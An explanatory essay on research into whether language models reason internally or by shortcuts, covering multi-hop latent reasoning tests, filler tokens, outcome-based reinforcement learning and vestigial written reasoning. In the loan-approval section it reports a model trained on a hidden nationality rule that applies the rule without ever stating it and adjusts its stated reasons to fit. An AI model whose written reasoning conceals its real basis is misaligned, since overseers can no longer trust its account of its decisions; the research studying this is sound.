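Even a complete description of a finished network wouldn't explain why training produced it, but copies saved during training can at least show what came first. Nikankin and colleagues examined the language model Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, when it first became good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. At every stage they tested, its right answers depended mainly on rules of thumb. On average across these stages, 79% of the rules' combined contribution came from rules that were still present at the end. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced another method, or that the model had changed suddenly, as happens in grokking.

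The researchers suggest that models may learn simple strategies early and then keep reinforcing them. That is plausible, but how these models tokenize numbers may also have mattered. Pythia receives a number such as 226 as a single token, whereas the method taught in school works on separate digits. That method may have been much harder for Pythia to learn than it seems, so the result doesn't show that training favours rules of thumb over an algorithm that is equally easy to learn.

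Bush and colleagues saved copies of their Sokoban network every million steps for the first 50 million. The copies whose plans the probes could read most accurately also tended to gain the most from extra computing time, so the plans and the ability to improve them seem to have developed together. Sokoban should favour search because it has many different levels, which makes memorised solutions of little use, and because mistakes can be impossible to undo. The network is also recurrent, which Vendrov had accepted as a reason to expect search, but recurrence doesn't seem to be essential, since the researchers also report evidence of planning in a network without it. Testing whether the variety of levels matters would require training the same network on a set of levels small enough to memorise and checking whether it still learned to plan.

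## Tests of large language models from the outside

Few people can look inside the most capable commercial models, so researchers mostly test them with carefully chosen questions. In some tests, the model must answer without writing anything first, which confines it to latent reasoning. In others, it can reason in writing, and researchers check whether it still succeeds when they change the problem. The results depend heavily on how recent the model is. In 2024 the best models usually failed to combine two facts without writing, except on a few kinds of question. By September 2026 one model could often combine four or five.

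### Facts that appear together

Suppose a model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth. It could recall that Johansson was born in 1984 and then that the United States hosted the 1984 Games. It could also answer "United States" without working out the year. Johansson is American, so many training texts mention her and the United States together, and "United States" is a likely answer to any question about a host country. A right answer therefore doesn't show that the model combined two facts.

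Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test that guards against both shortcuts. They kept a question only if its starting name and its answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents, which stood in for the models' real training data because most companies keep theirs private. They also discarded questions that the model still answered correctly with the name removed ("In the year the person was born, ..."). They scored each model only on questions where it got both separate facts right.

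The two best of the 41 models did very well when the linking fact was a country and very badly when it was a year.

| Model | Linked by a country | Linked by a year | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are low mainly because the intermediate answer is a year in about 96% of the 7,232 questions. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it got 92.8% right. The precautions also lowered scores, which were about three times as high on a similar set of questions without them.

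If models had a general procedure for chaining facts, it should work about equally well for countries and years. Yang and colleagues speculate that facts about countries appear together more often in training data. A university's name may also be so closely tied to its country that finding the country is hardly a separate step, in which case the 80% scores overstate how well the models chain facts.

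Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on statements like "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing". They also trained the models on two-step questions about other couples, to teach them how to combine such facts. The models learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. But when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance.

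Where a network stores its facts can't fully explain these failures. Kohli and colleagues had proposed this explanation for similar failures, since a lookup in a late layer can't feed one in an early layer. But if models stored facts in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also trained the early layers of Llama 3 8B on the first facts and later layers on the second to force the right order, and the model still failed.

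Llama answered some questions correctly when both facts had appeared in the same training document. This is weak evidence of chaining, because a model trained on a document that mentions Russ and then Showing learns to connect the two directly. The best evidence comes from questions that combine an invented fact with a real one. For instance, Llama was trained on the invented fact that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. It recalled the invented facts almost perfectly and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly. No training text could have linked the fictional person to the answer, so the model must have combined the facts.

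Balesni and colleagues call this success surprising and don't explain it. Experiments on small networks suggest one possible explanation, that a model can use a fact in the second step only if some training text required it to do so. Ordinary text may often require models to use facts about Scala this way, but nothing in the fine-tuning data required it for Hay's birthplace.

### Two, three and four steps

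Newer models do much better, even on questions designed to make shortcuts difficult. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Other questions use a number to identify the winner of a Nobel Prize or an Oscar in a particular year, or a US state by its order of joining the union. Few documents are likely to connect such facts. Greenblatt also chose question types for which always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

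GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step ones. The table gives results for two later models with and without filler (the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer).

| Model | Two steps | Two steps, with filler | Three steps | Three steps, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

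No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. If Gemini 3 Pro were equally likely to make an error at every step, a score of 60% on two-step questions would imply about 46% on three-step questions and 36% on four-step questions. Its actual scores fell faster, as they would if the model were running out of layers. But the longer questions also used different facts, so the comparison is rough.

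The difficulty seems to lie in recalling facts one after another. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89% when it had to add two recalled numbers, such as an element's atomic number and someone's age at death. It can look up both numbers at once. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, it scored 36%. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 85.7% to 7.3% with the same added step. Yet when Greenblatt put all the facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 chained three lookups perfectly and four lookups more than 75% of the time. A model can read facts in the prompt at many of its layers, but it may be able to recall a stored fact at only a few.

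The figures for Gemini are less certain than the others because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt instead wrote the start of the model's reply and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned in writing without the service reporting it, which would inflate its scores. The unusual format could also have lowered them.

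### Why filler helps

If a model has seen a question with its answer and is recalling the pair, filler such as counting to 300 shouldn't help. One commenter on an earlier post, *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens*, argued that filler should never help, because text that is the same for every task can't provide information about any of them.

Filler tokens add no information, but they allow the model to do more computation. It can process the question again at each filler token, and the answer can draw on the results. Unlike written reasoning, filler doesn't add sequential steps, because the text is fixed in advance and nothing computed in the last layer can return to the first. It adds parallel computation, which might let a model try several lookups or keep intermediate results separate.

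Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that the position of the filler matters. On problems with several linked equations, putting up to about 500 dots or numbers between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to as much as 61%. Filler before the question didn't help on any of their tasks. This counts against the idea that filler helps merely because an unusual prompt makes the model answer more carefully. Their tests of model internals also found intermediate results at the filler positions.

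Filler doesn't help every model. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on randomly generated arithmetic and four-digit multiplication. Counting to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45.8% to 57.0% on the arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on the multiplication. Qwen3-235B gained nothing from counting on either task. With no worked examples in the prompt, however, other filler improved its multiplication even when the experimenters blocked attention from the filler positions to the question, so that gain can't have come from extra computation on the question. Some filler also made models stop using the required answer format.

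If filler provides useful computation, that is evidence against a stored answer but not against shortcuts in general. A model that guesses by weighing many weak cues could also benefit from extra computation. An improvement from filler is stronger evidence of chaining when the questions offer few cues, as Greenblatt's were designed to do.

### The newest models without written reasoning

Ward, Gould and Woodruff (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compared models with people on 43 sets of tasks. They estimated how long people need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of solving without written reasoning. For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. They regard the estimate as an imperfect measure of reasoning because some of the tasks test factual recall.

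GPT-6 Astra went well beyond this trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts its time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly every task in ten of the task sets. To get a sensible curve, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. Without these imaginary sets, the estimate on tasks with short answers was 2.5 hours.

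The scores themselves don't depend on this assumption. Accuracy without written reasoning rose from 39% for GPT-5.5 to 77% for Astra on competition mathematics, and from 63% to 100% on chains of up to ten lookups in the prompt. Adding 500 filler numbers raised the mathematics score by another 12 points. But Astra solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which are related number puzzles, so its latent reasoning is still very uneven.

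Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, tested Astra on newly invented questions, whose answers the model was unlikely to have stored. One group of questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the person Belgrade's airport is named after. The longer versions describe Belgrade instead of naming it, so the model must first identify the city.

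| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the last national capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Accuracy falls with each added step, as it would if the model had to work through the steps. A model that guessed from the end of the question should do about equally well on all four versions, because the answer is the same every time. This was an informal test of 24 questions, with 20 to 50 attempts at each. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle four or five steps where Sol could handle two or three, even when some of the facts are fairly obscure.

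Subramani suspects that Astra does better because it runs some of its layers more than once in each forward pass. Repeating layers would give the model another chance to recall facts stored in early layers, as it did for the small networks that Kohli and colleagues trained. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka discusses this design as one of the rumours about Astra's architecture. If the rumours are right, the improvement may come as much from the architecture as from anything that training favours. Subramani also reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence, not to the repeated layers.

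### Altered, unfamiliar and longer problems

Once a model can write out its reasoning, the limit on sequential steps matters much less, but the model may still have memorised the answers to test problems. Altered-problem tests therefore change a problem that the model has probably seen. If an exercise about 12 apples becomes one about 17 pears, the method still works but the memorised answer is wrong. A tester can also keep the familiar wording and change what the problem requires. In a well-known riddle, a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. If the tester changes the boat so that it holds all three, one crossing is enough, but a model that relies on the familiar wording will still give the old sequence of trips.

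These changes test for different shortcuts. A model may have learned a method that works with any numbers and still apply it to any problem that mentions a wolf, a goat and a boat. Passing the test with new numbers therefore doesn't show that the model has worked out what the problem requires.

Randomly generated problems test more strictly for memorised answers, because the model can't have seen most of them. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt generated arithmetic expressions with six to eight whole numbers from −99 to 99. There are 199⁶, or about 60 trillion, ways to choose six such numbers, before counting the choice of operations. Opus 4.5 solved about 47% of these problems without written working or filler tokens. It can't have stored the answers, but it may well have used rules of thumb like those that Nikankin and colleagues found inside smaller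 models.

The same work offers a way to detect memorised problems without altering them. On several older collections of competition problems, Opus 4.5 answered 80–90% correctly without written reasoning, and did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones. A model that was solving the problems should do worse on the hard ones, so Greenblatt assembled 907 mostly easy problems from more obscure sources. On these, Opus 4.5 did worse as difficulty rose. It scored 45% overall without written reasoning and 90.6% with it.

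In a Santa Fe Institute study, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues found that reasoning models can do very well on benchmarks, such as a set of visual analogy puzzles, by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'", according to Quanta Magazine. Suppose, for example, that a puzzle shows several grids of coloured shapes and what each turns into. The intended rule is to keep the largest shape, but in every example the largest shape is also nearest the top. A model that keeps the top shape will still get full marks if the test grid has the same arrangement.

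A high score on such puzzles therefore doesn't show that a model found the rule their designers intended. As with the stars and moons, the examples fit both rules equally well, so only a grid in which the largest shape isn't at the top would show which one the model used.

Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" (2025), the best-known criticism of written reasoning, reported that models trained to reason in writing suffered a "complete accuracy collapse" under what Quanta Magazine calls surprisingly simple conditions. The linguist Tal Linzen's group at New York University published similar results. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that Apple's results were wrong, because they came from a quirk in how companies had trained models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem and that it would be interesting to revisit the tests.

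A sudden collapse in accuracy on larger problems doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the right procedure. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another, n discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Suppose a model uses the right procedure for any number of discs, but makes each move correctly only 99.9% of the time and never notices its mistakes. It would solve the puzzle with 7 discs (127 moves) about 88% of the time, with 10 discs (1,023 moves) about 36% of the time, and with 12 discs (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time.

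Such a model would still be unreliable. Linzen thinks an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning. This standard is more useful to anyone who has to depend on the answer, and it is easier to test than whether a model is really thinking.

### What the mathematics of 2026 rules out

In 2026, AI resolved open mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades. In May, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says, roughly, that if a set of polynomial formulas scales volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, other polynomial formulas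 can undo it.

These results rule out the simplest form of the shortcut explanation, in which the model retrieves a stored answer, because nobody had an answer for it to store. A lucky guess about whether a conjecture is true, which has only two possible outcomes, wouldn't have been enough either, because a proof has to be valid throughout and a counterexample has to meet exact conditions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force.

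They also show that any limit on the number of steps models can chain when they write is well above what the tests without writing would suggest. Written reasoning gives a model thousands of forward passes, and the model can go back and correct an earlier line, so errors needn't build up as they do in the Tower of Hanoi example.

The results don't show which internal procedure produced the proof. A model could find a counterexample by working out what properties it must have and solving for formulas that have them. Or it could propose many formulas that resemble ones in its training data, test each of them, and keep adjusting those that come close. Both methods could produce the same formulas. They would also both use intermediate results, so either could count as a reasoning-based solution, but only the second depends mainly on resemblance to earlier examples. The model's written reasoning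 might show which method it appeared to follow, but may not match what happened inside the model. For the unit distance problem, OpenAI published only a summary of the model's written reasoning, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

Success on open problems is also limited evidence about what training favours. Stored answers and familiar cues help a model very little on these problems, so success on them shows what it can do when such shortcuts fail. The same model may still take a shortcut on an everyday question where one works, as Haiku partly did when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

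### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies AI planning at Arizona State University, accepts that these models work but doubts that they reason as their writing suggests. In Quanta Magazine, he proposes that they perform "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a model combines pieces that resemble its training examples into a plausible result. The text it writes before its answer makes useful pieces more likely to come up, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory.

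The hypothesis would explain why models have improved so much at mathematics and programming. Software can check answers in these fields, which provides plenty of examples and clear training signals. A model could learn what successful steps look like without learning a general method. It would then fail on problems that need more steps than its training prepared it for, which is how Kambhampati interprets Apple's results. Kambhampati and Mitchell also point out that many of the best systems include ordinary software that checks the model's output, so the success of the whole system may be weak evidence of the model's own ability.

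Bubeck rejects this explanation for the unit distance result. Asked whether the model had used outside help, such as proof-checking software, he said that it reasons as a human would, and that humans don't use such software when they reason. If the model worked alone, its success can't be credited to an external checker. But that success doesn't show that it reasons like a human, since a very different procedure could also produce a correct proof.

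Kambhampati also argues that, given how language models learn, describing the steps before giving the solution should be much harder than just guessing the solution, so it would make little sense for a model to do it. This is plausible for questions with familiar answers, but it isn't true in general. The small transformers that Tsilivis and colleagues trained on counters, for example, needed written steps to learn the task. Guessing a complete proof of an unsolved problem is also surely harder than building one line by line.

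Part of the disagreement is about how much "retrieval" covers. If a model retrieves a technique, applies it to a result it has just derived, and uses the outcome to choose the next technique, it is reasoning in the sense used here, even if every technique came from its training data. Human mathematicians also reuse techniques they have learned. The retrieval hypothesis is more distinctive if it means that success depends on how closely a problem resembles the training examples, even when the required steps are the same.

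That version can be tested, and some results from models answering without written reasoning fit it. Yang and colleagues found that models combined facts far better when the link between them was a country than when it was a year, although the questions had the same structure. Astra's success on newly invented questions suggests that closely resembling a particular training example matters less than it did, at least for that model. A fairer test of written reasoning would match problems by the number and type of steps, vary how familiar they look, and use models as capable as those that produced the 2026 proofs.

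## Reinforcement learning on final answers and the role of written reasoning

Written reasoning lets a model chain more steps than fit into one forward pass, but the model has to learn to write it and to use it. Companies train many reasoning models with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final answer. The model writes several responses to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the better ones more likely. In a simple version of GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the push on response i is

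A_i = r_i − (average reward of the group)

where r_i is its reward. If three of four responses are right and earn 1 while the fourth earns 0, each right response gets a push of 0.25 and the wrong one gets −0.75. The push applies to every token in a response, including reasoning that didn't help. If all four responses are right, the push is zero and nothing changes.

### Models that stopped writing

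In *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) made written reasoning optional. They trained six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, using three reinforcement learning algorithms. A correct final answer earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 5. An acceptable format earned another 3 points and an unacceptable one lost 4. The strict format rule required a marked thinking block followed by a marked answer block. The flexible rule required only an answer block, though the model could still think first or alternate between thinking and answer blocks.

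They report that under the flexible rule every model stopped writing thinking blocks, often with a loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen-2.5 7B scored 85.5% under the flexible rule and 92.4% under the strict rule. Across six models and four sets of tasks, the strict rule gave higher accuracy in 21 of 24 comparisons.

The rewards may explain why training led Qwen to drop the thinking block despite the lower accuracy. A model with accuracy p earns an average of 3p − 5(1 − p), or 8p − 5, for correctness, so at these accuracies Qwen lost about 0.55 points per question. But a formatting mistake lowers the reward by 7 points. If writing both blocks made such mistakes 8 percentage points more likely early in training, leaving one out would have raised the average reward. Qwen might have made fewer mistakes later, but by then its samples contained no thinking blocks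 for training to reinforce. Sanyal and colleagues similarly suggest that the steady format reward influenced training more than the noisier correctness reward.

The models may also have moved some of their reasoning into the answer block, which could contain any text. Of the paper's three sample responses, one starts its answer block by defining variables for the speeds of a ship and a river, and another first works out the area of a circle. The third gives only "10", where the right answer is 13. All three answers are wrong, and in one training run the responses became much shorter, so the models probably did lose useful steps. But Sanyal and colleagues don't report how often the answer blocks contained working, so nobody can tell how much of the reasoning was lost rather than moved.

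The prompts also differed. The strict rule's prompt told the model to think first, while the flexible rule's prompt told it that it could think if it was "not comfortable answering the question". The researchers describe this second wording as neutral, but it suggests that a confident model should answer immediately.

Their other experiments are weaker evidence that training avoids reasoning. In one, they rewarded three formats equally: a final answer in a box, that box inside an answer block, and a thinking block followed by that answer block. A response in the hardest format also satisfied the other two, so it earned all three rewards. According to the paper's introduction, the models never learned the hardest format, but according to its results section, they learned it last, after making substantial progress on the medium one. The results section is more credible because it describes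 the reward curves in detail. The models also had to learn the formats in roughly this order, since a format that includes the easier ones can never be more common than they are.

When the hardest format earned four times the reward of the easiest, the models learned the medium and hard formats together, after making little progress on either for 150 to 200 steps. So the models learned to write thinking blocks when the reward for them was high enough, although the paper's abstract describes the collapse as persisting under such rewards.

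In a further test, the formats were mutually exclusive and earned equal reward, and every run settled on the easiest one, which only required the response to end with a boxed answer. A model could still write pages of working before the box, so the result is evidence about the choice of format markers more than about reasoning.

The researchers also varied a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a weak penalty, the model learned the short answer-only format. With a strong one, it kept writing longer responses and received less reward. The short format therefore came from training rather than from a habit the model already had.

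### A proof that final answers can teach steps

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove a result that seems to contradict this. Their task resembles the delivery puzzle with two vans. The model reads the legs of two separate routes in random order, followed by the name of a town on one of them, and has to name the last stop on that route. It writes one town at a time until it writes either route's last stop. It receives a reward of 1 if that stop is the right one and 0 otherwise, regardless of which towns it wrote before.

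With a single van, a network could look for the town that no leg leaves. Here two towns fit, so a network that uses this shortcut has to guess between them and is right half the time.

Their first theorem is about models that must answer in one forward pass. For any fixed number of layers, there is a route length at which no setting of the weights gets every puzzle right. The proof assumes that numerical precision is limited and that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. It shows that a network that could solve these puzzles at every length could also track five objects through any number of reshuffles, which is probably impossible at fixed depth. A deep network could still handle quite long routes by joining legs in pairs.

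Writing out the steps makes the task easy enough for a single layer, which only has to find the leg that leaves the current town and write down where it leads. But the reward doesn't require this. A model could wander back and forth along the right route, almost never crossing to the other one, until it happened to reach the end. It would earn nearly full reward however long its response was.

The other two theorems are about which procedure training finds. Let n be the number of towns on each route. Suppose that a fraction c of the training puzzles start within a fixed number of legs from the end, and that the rest start far away. Then after a training time of at most the order of

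n² / (c ε²)

every step the model writes follows the route forwards with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This holds wherever the van starts, including distances that never came up in training. Halving the share of short puzzles doubles the bound.

If there are no short puzzles, and every training puzzle starts at least a fixed fraction of the route from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes during training, even over a training time that grows exponentially with n.

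A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model takes a correct step with probability p and otherwise jumps to a place from which both ends are equally likely. With k legs left, it earns

½ + ½ pᵏ

on average. The slope of this with respect to p, which is how much a small improvement in each step raises the reward, is ½ k pᵏ⁻¹. When p is 0.6, the slope is 0.54 with three legs left and about 0.0000055 with thirty, roughly 100,000 times less. Short puzzles therefore do nearly all of the early teaching. The same rule works at every town, so what the model learns from them also helps with long ones. Once p reaches 0.95, the slope for thirty legs is 3.4, and long puzzles provide a strong signal too. This is another case of the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues described for search.

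The proof assumes a model with part of the solution already built in. The model has one simplified attention layer, and training changes only where it attends. The weights that read off the two towns in a leg are fixed. The model can output only towns, can't repeat the previous one, and starts with a slight preference for going forwards. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the main results held in experiments without most of these restrictions, though the starting model must have some ability.

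They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, on systems of arithmetic equations, rewarding it for the right answer and the required format. They tested it on problems of difficulty 15.

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training on easier problems worked far better than training on the test problems themselves. The benefit of easy problems was still large when the number of difficulty levels stayed the same, so greater variety doesn't explain it. But training on only very easy problems failed. In a version where the equations formed a single chain, a language model labelled 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the chain back from the question and then computing the values in order.

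### Why the results differ

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the best-known case of written reasoning that grew under outcome rewards. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rewards for R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, depended on whether its answer and format were correct, not directly on the content of its reasoning. DeepSeek reported that the model's reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training as it got better at competition mathematics.

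The format reward can explain why R1-Zero kept a thinking block but not why the block got longer, since a single sentence would have earned the reward. Some of the growth may come from the algorithm. The original GRPO divides a response's contribution to the training update by its length, so a long wrong answer is penalised less per token than a short one. Sanyal and colleagues chose a variant designed to correct this kind of bias. But R1-Zero's gain in accuracy suggests much of the extra text was useful.

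Written reasoning can also shrink with little loss of accuracy. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to produce a final answer from several candidate solutions to a problem. Responses quickly became shorter at every model size, often until the model merely repeated the instructions for the thinking block. A version trained to answer without thinking was only slightly less accurate. The candidates already contained worked solutions, so the model had little reasoning left to do.

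These results are compatible if outcome rewards strengthen whatever text accompanies high reward in the model's own samples. In the two-route puzzle, skipping the steps gives a reward of 0.5 and following the route gives nearly 1, so training favours following it as long as short puzzles provide a signal. On hard mathematics, longer reasoning often turns a wrong answer into a right one. In the experiments with optional thinking blocks, the models could already solve most of the school problems with little or no marked reasoning, and a formatting mistake was penalised nearly as much as a wrong answer. Neither the proof nor those experiments shows a general preference for or against reasoning. The proof also doesn't cover the hardest case for reasoning, a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, because the best shortcut in its task is right only half the time.

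### Answers without the reasoning

A model may not need the reasoning it writes. In *Do models say what they learn?*, Andy Arditi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to approve or reject loan applications. Each application gave random details such as age, income, occupation and nationality. The reward followed a hidden rule to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The model could earn up to 2 points for the right recommendation, up to half a point for a valid answer, and up to half a point for following the required format, which included a reasoning section.

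The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it in 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of responses, hardly more than the 42.8% before training, mostly while summarising the application, and never gave it as a reason. Instead, it adapted its other reasons. When a Canadian applicant's expenses exceeded income by $1,090, the model treated the gap as minor, but it treated the same gap as a serious risk after the researchers changed only the nationality to American.

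In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph predicted that the trained model would mostly follow the rule even if it had to answer immediately. When Arditi tested this, the model's recommendations without reasoning matched the rule 73.6% of the time with the original instructions, which asked for an analysis, and 81.3% with instructions that asked only for a recommendation. Guessing would match the rule about half the time, so these scores are consistent with the model applying the rule to 47% and 63% of the applications and guessing on the rest. Biddulph argues that the match rate fell from 99.5% because the format was unfamiliar, and concludes that the reasoning is vestigial, a leftover from training that the model no longer needs.

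In another test, Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, kept that reasoning, and changed the nationality in the application. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. If the model had ignored its reasoning and read the nationality directly, nearly all should have changed. So when the reasoning is there, the model mostly relies on it, even though it can often manage without it. The nationality seems to influence which reasons the model writes, and those reasons influence the recommendation.

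The loan results illustrate the difference between what is sufficient for an answer and what is necessary, which also matters in activation patching. The written text is usually enough to determine the recommendation, but the model has another route to the same answer. Biddulph allows that the text may contain some indicator of nationality that the model reads later, and regards this as latent reasoning with extra steps. That fairly describes the rule, which the model applies without stating it, but the text isn't useless.

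A network also needs only one lookup to apply the loan rule, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks that take many steps.

### A race between writing and answering directly

In Biddulph's explanation of leftover reasoning, the model may earn higher rewards early in training when it states the right reason, and training then reinforces such statements. Meanwhile, the model may be learning to find the answer in a single forward pass. Once it can do this reliably, responses earn the same reward whether or not they state the reason, so training favours neither kind. The model then keeps producing whatever mixture of the two it had reached by that point.

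This follows from the formula for the push. When every response earns the same reward, the push is zero, so useless sentences are as likely to stay as useful ones. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), for example, researchers trained four-layer transformers to write out the results of 32 reshuffles of five objects. Once the models were always right, the researchers applied reinforcement learning. Every sample earned full reward, and the models didn't change.

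The loan experiments offer some evidence for the first part of the explanation. Arditi and colleagues tried rules based on other details, such as gender, education, or whether income exceeded expenses. After training, the model generally gave the relevant detail as a reason more often if doing so had tended to go with right answers before training, and less often if it had tended to go with wrong ones. But the changes were modest, and a language model had to judge what counted as giving a reason, which the researchers found hard to define. Nobody has yet tracked the two methods through a training run to see whether they compete as Biddulph describes.

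The race resembles gradient starvation, in which a cue that a network has already learned slows the learning of others. Unlike ordinary gradient starvation, it can preserve written steps as well as prevent them from developing. If a model learns to write the steps first, training may give it little signal to learn them internally. If it first learns to reach the answer without them, it may keep writing steps it doesn't use.

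A commenter on Biddulph's post doubted that much leftover text would remain in a model trained with a length penalty and tested on familiar inputs. Biddulph agreed that such a penalty would probably remove it, and expected the loan model to end up writing nothing. The loan model earned part of its reward for including a reasoning section, whereas the flexible rule in Sanyal's experiments gave the same reward without one. This difference helps to explain why the loan model kept its reasoning while Sanyal's models dropped their thinking blocks.

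### Training on irrelevant reasoning

If a model needs the content of its written steps, training it on the wrong steps should make it perform worse. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics*, using mazes of 30 by 30 cells. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to write out a search by the path-finding algorithm A*, followed by a route to the goal. The search listed each cell the algorithm considered and each cell it finished with. For other models, they swapped the searches between training problems, so that each maze kept its own correct route but came with a correct search of a different maze. They also trained a model on routes alone.

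On new mazes without loops, the model trained on routes alone solved 10.0%, the one trained on correct searches solved 79.9%, and the one trained on swapped searches solved 83.3%. On another type of maze, swapped searches raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%. The models trained on swapped searches never wrote a search that was valid for the maze they were given.

Quanta Magazine reported that, in this study, replacing correct reasoning with irrelevant reasoning didn't reduce a model's performance. The researchers made the replacement in the training data. They didn't show that a model trained on correct searches could still solve a maze when given an irrelevant search. A model trained only on irrelevant searches can learn to ignore their content and still benefit from the extra tokens, as models can with filler text.

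Reinforcement learning on final answers didn't reliably repair the searches either. For one model trained on correct searches, it raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% but lowered the share of correct routes that came with a valid search from 81.1% to 43.4%. For a model trained on a different type of maze, nearly all the searches stayed valid. Neither result is surprising, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the search is valid.

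Puduppully and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, repeated the experiment on arithmetic word problems and got a very different result. A program generated the problems and could check every step. The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations. The table shows their accuracy after training on examples with different kinds of reasoning. Always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time.

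| Reasoning in the training examples | 15 operations | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| Correct, with the first 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| Correct, with the first 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| None | 24.7% | 18.0% |
| Steps from another problem | 19.9% | 16.5% |

Models trained on swapped steps answered nearly every question correctly on problems with up to four operations, but on longer problems they did worse than a model that wrote no reasoning. So the content of the steps matters a great deal once a problem needs many of them. The mazes may be different because the answer to a maze is a long series of moves, which lets the model keep computing while it writes them, whereas the answer to an arithmetic problem is a single number.

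The scrambled examples show that text can be useful without being readable. When the first 30% of sentences in the examples were scrambled, the model learned to write a jumble of words and numbers followed by normal sentences. None of its reasoning passed the checker, but it solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the model without reasoning.

Even the model trained only on correct steps sometimes reached the right answer through invalid steps. This was rare on problems of familiar length, with 0.5% of correct answers affected at 15 operations, but the share rose to 31.6% at 23 operations. More than half of these invalid solutions had no visible error in arithmetic or form. Most of them used the wrong quantity in a step, which a reader could notice only by checking the step against the problem.

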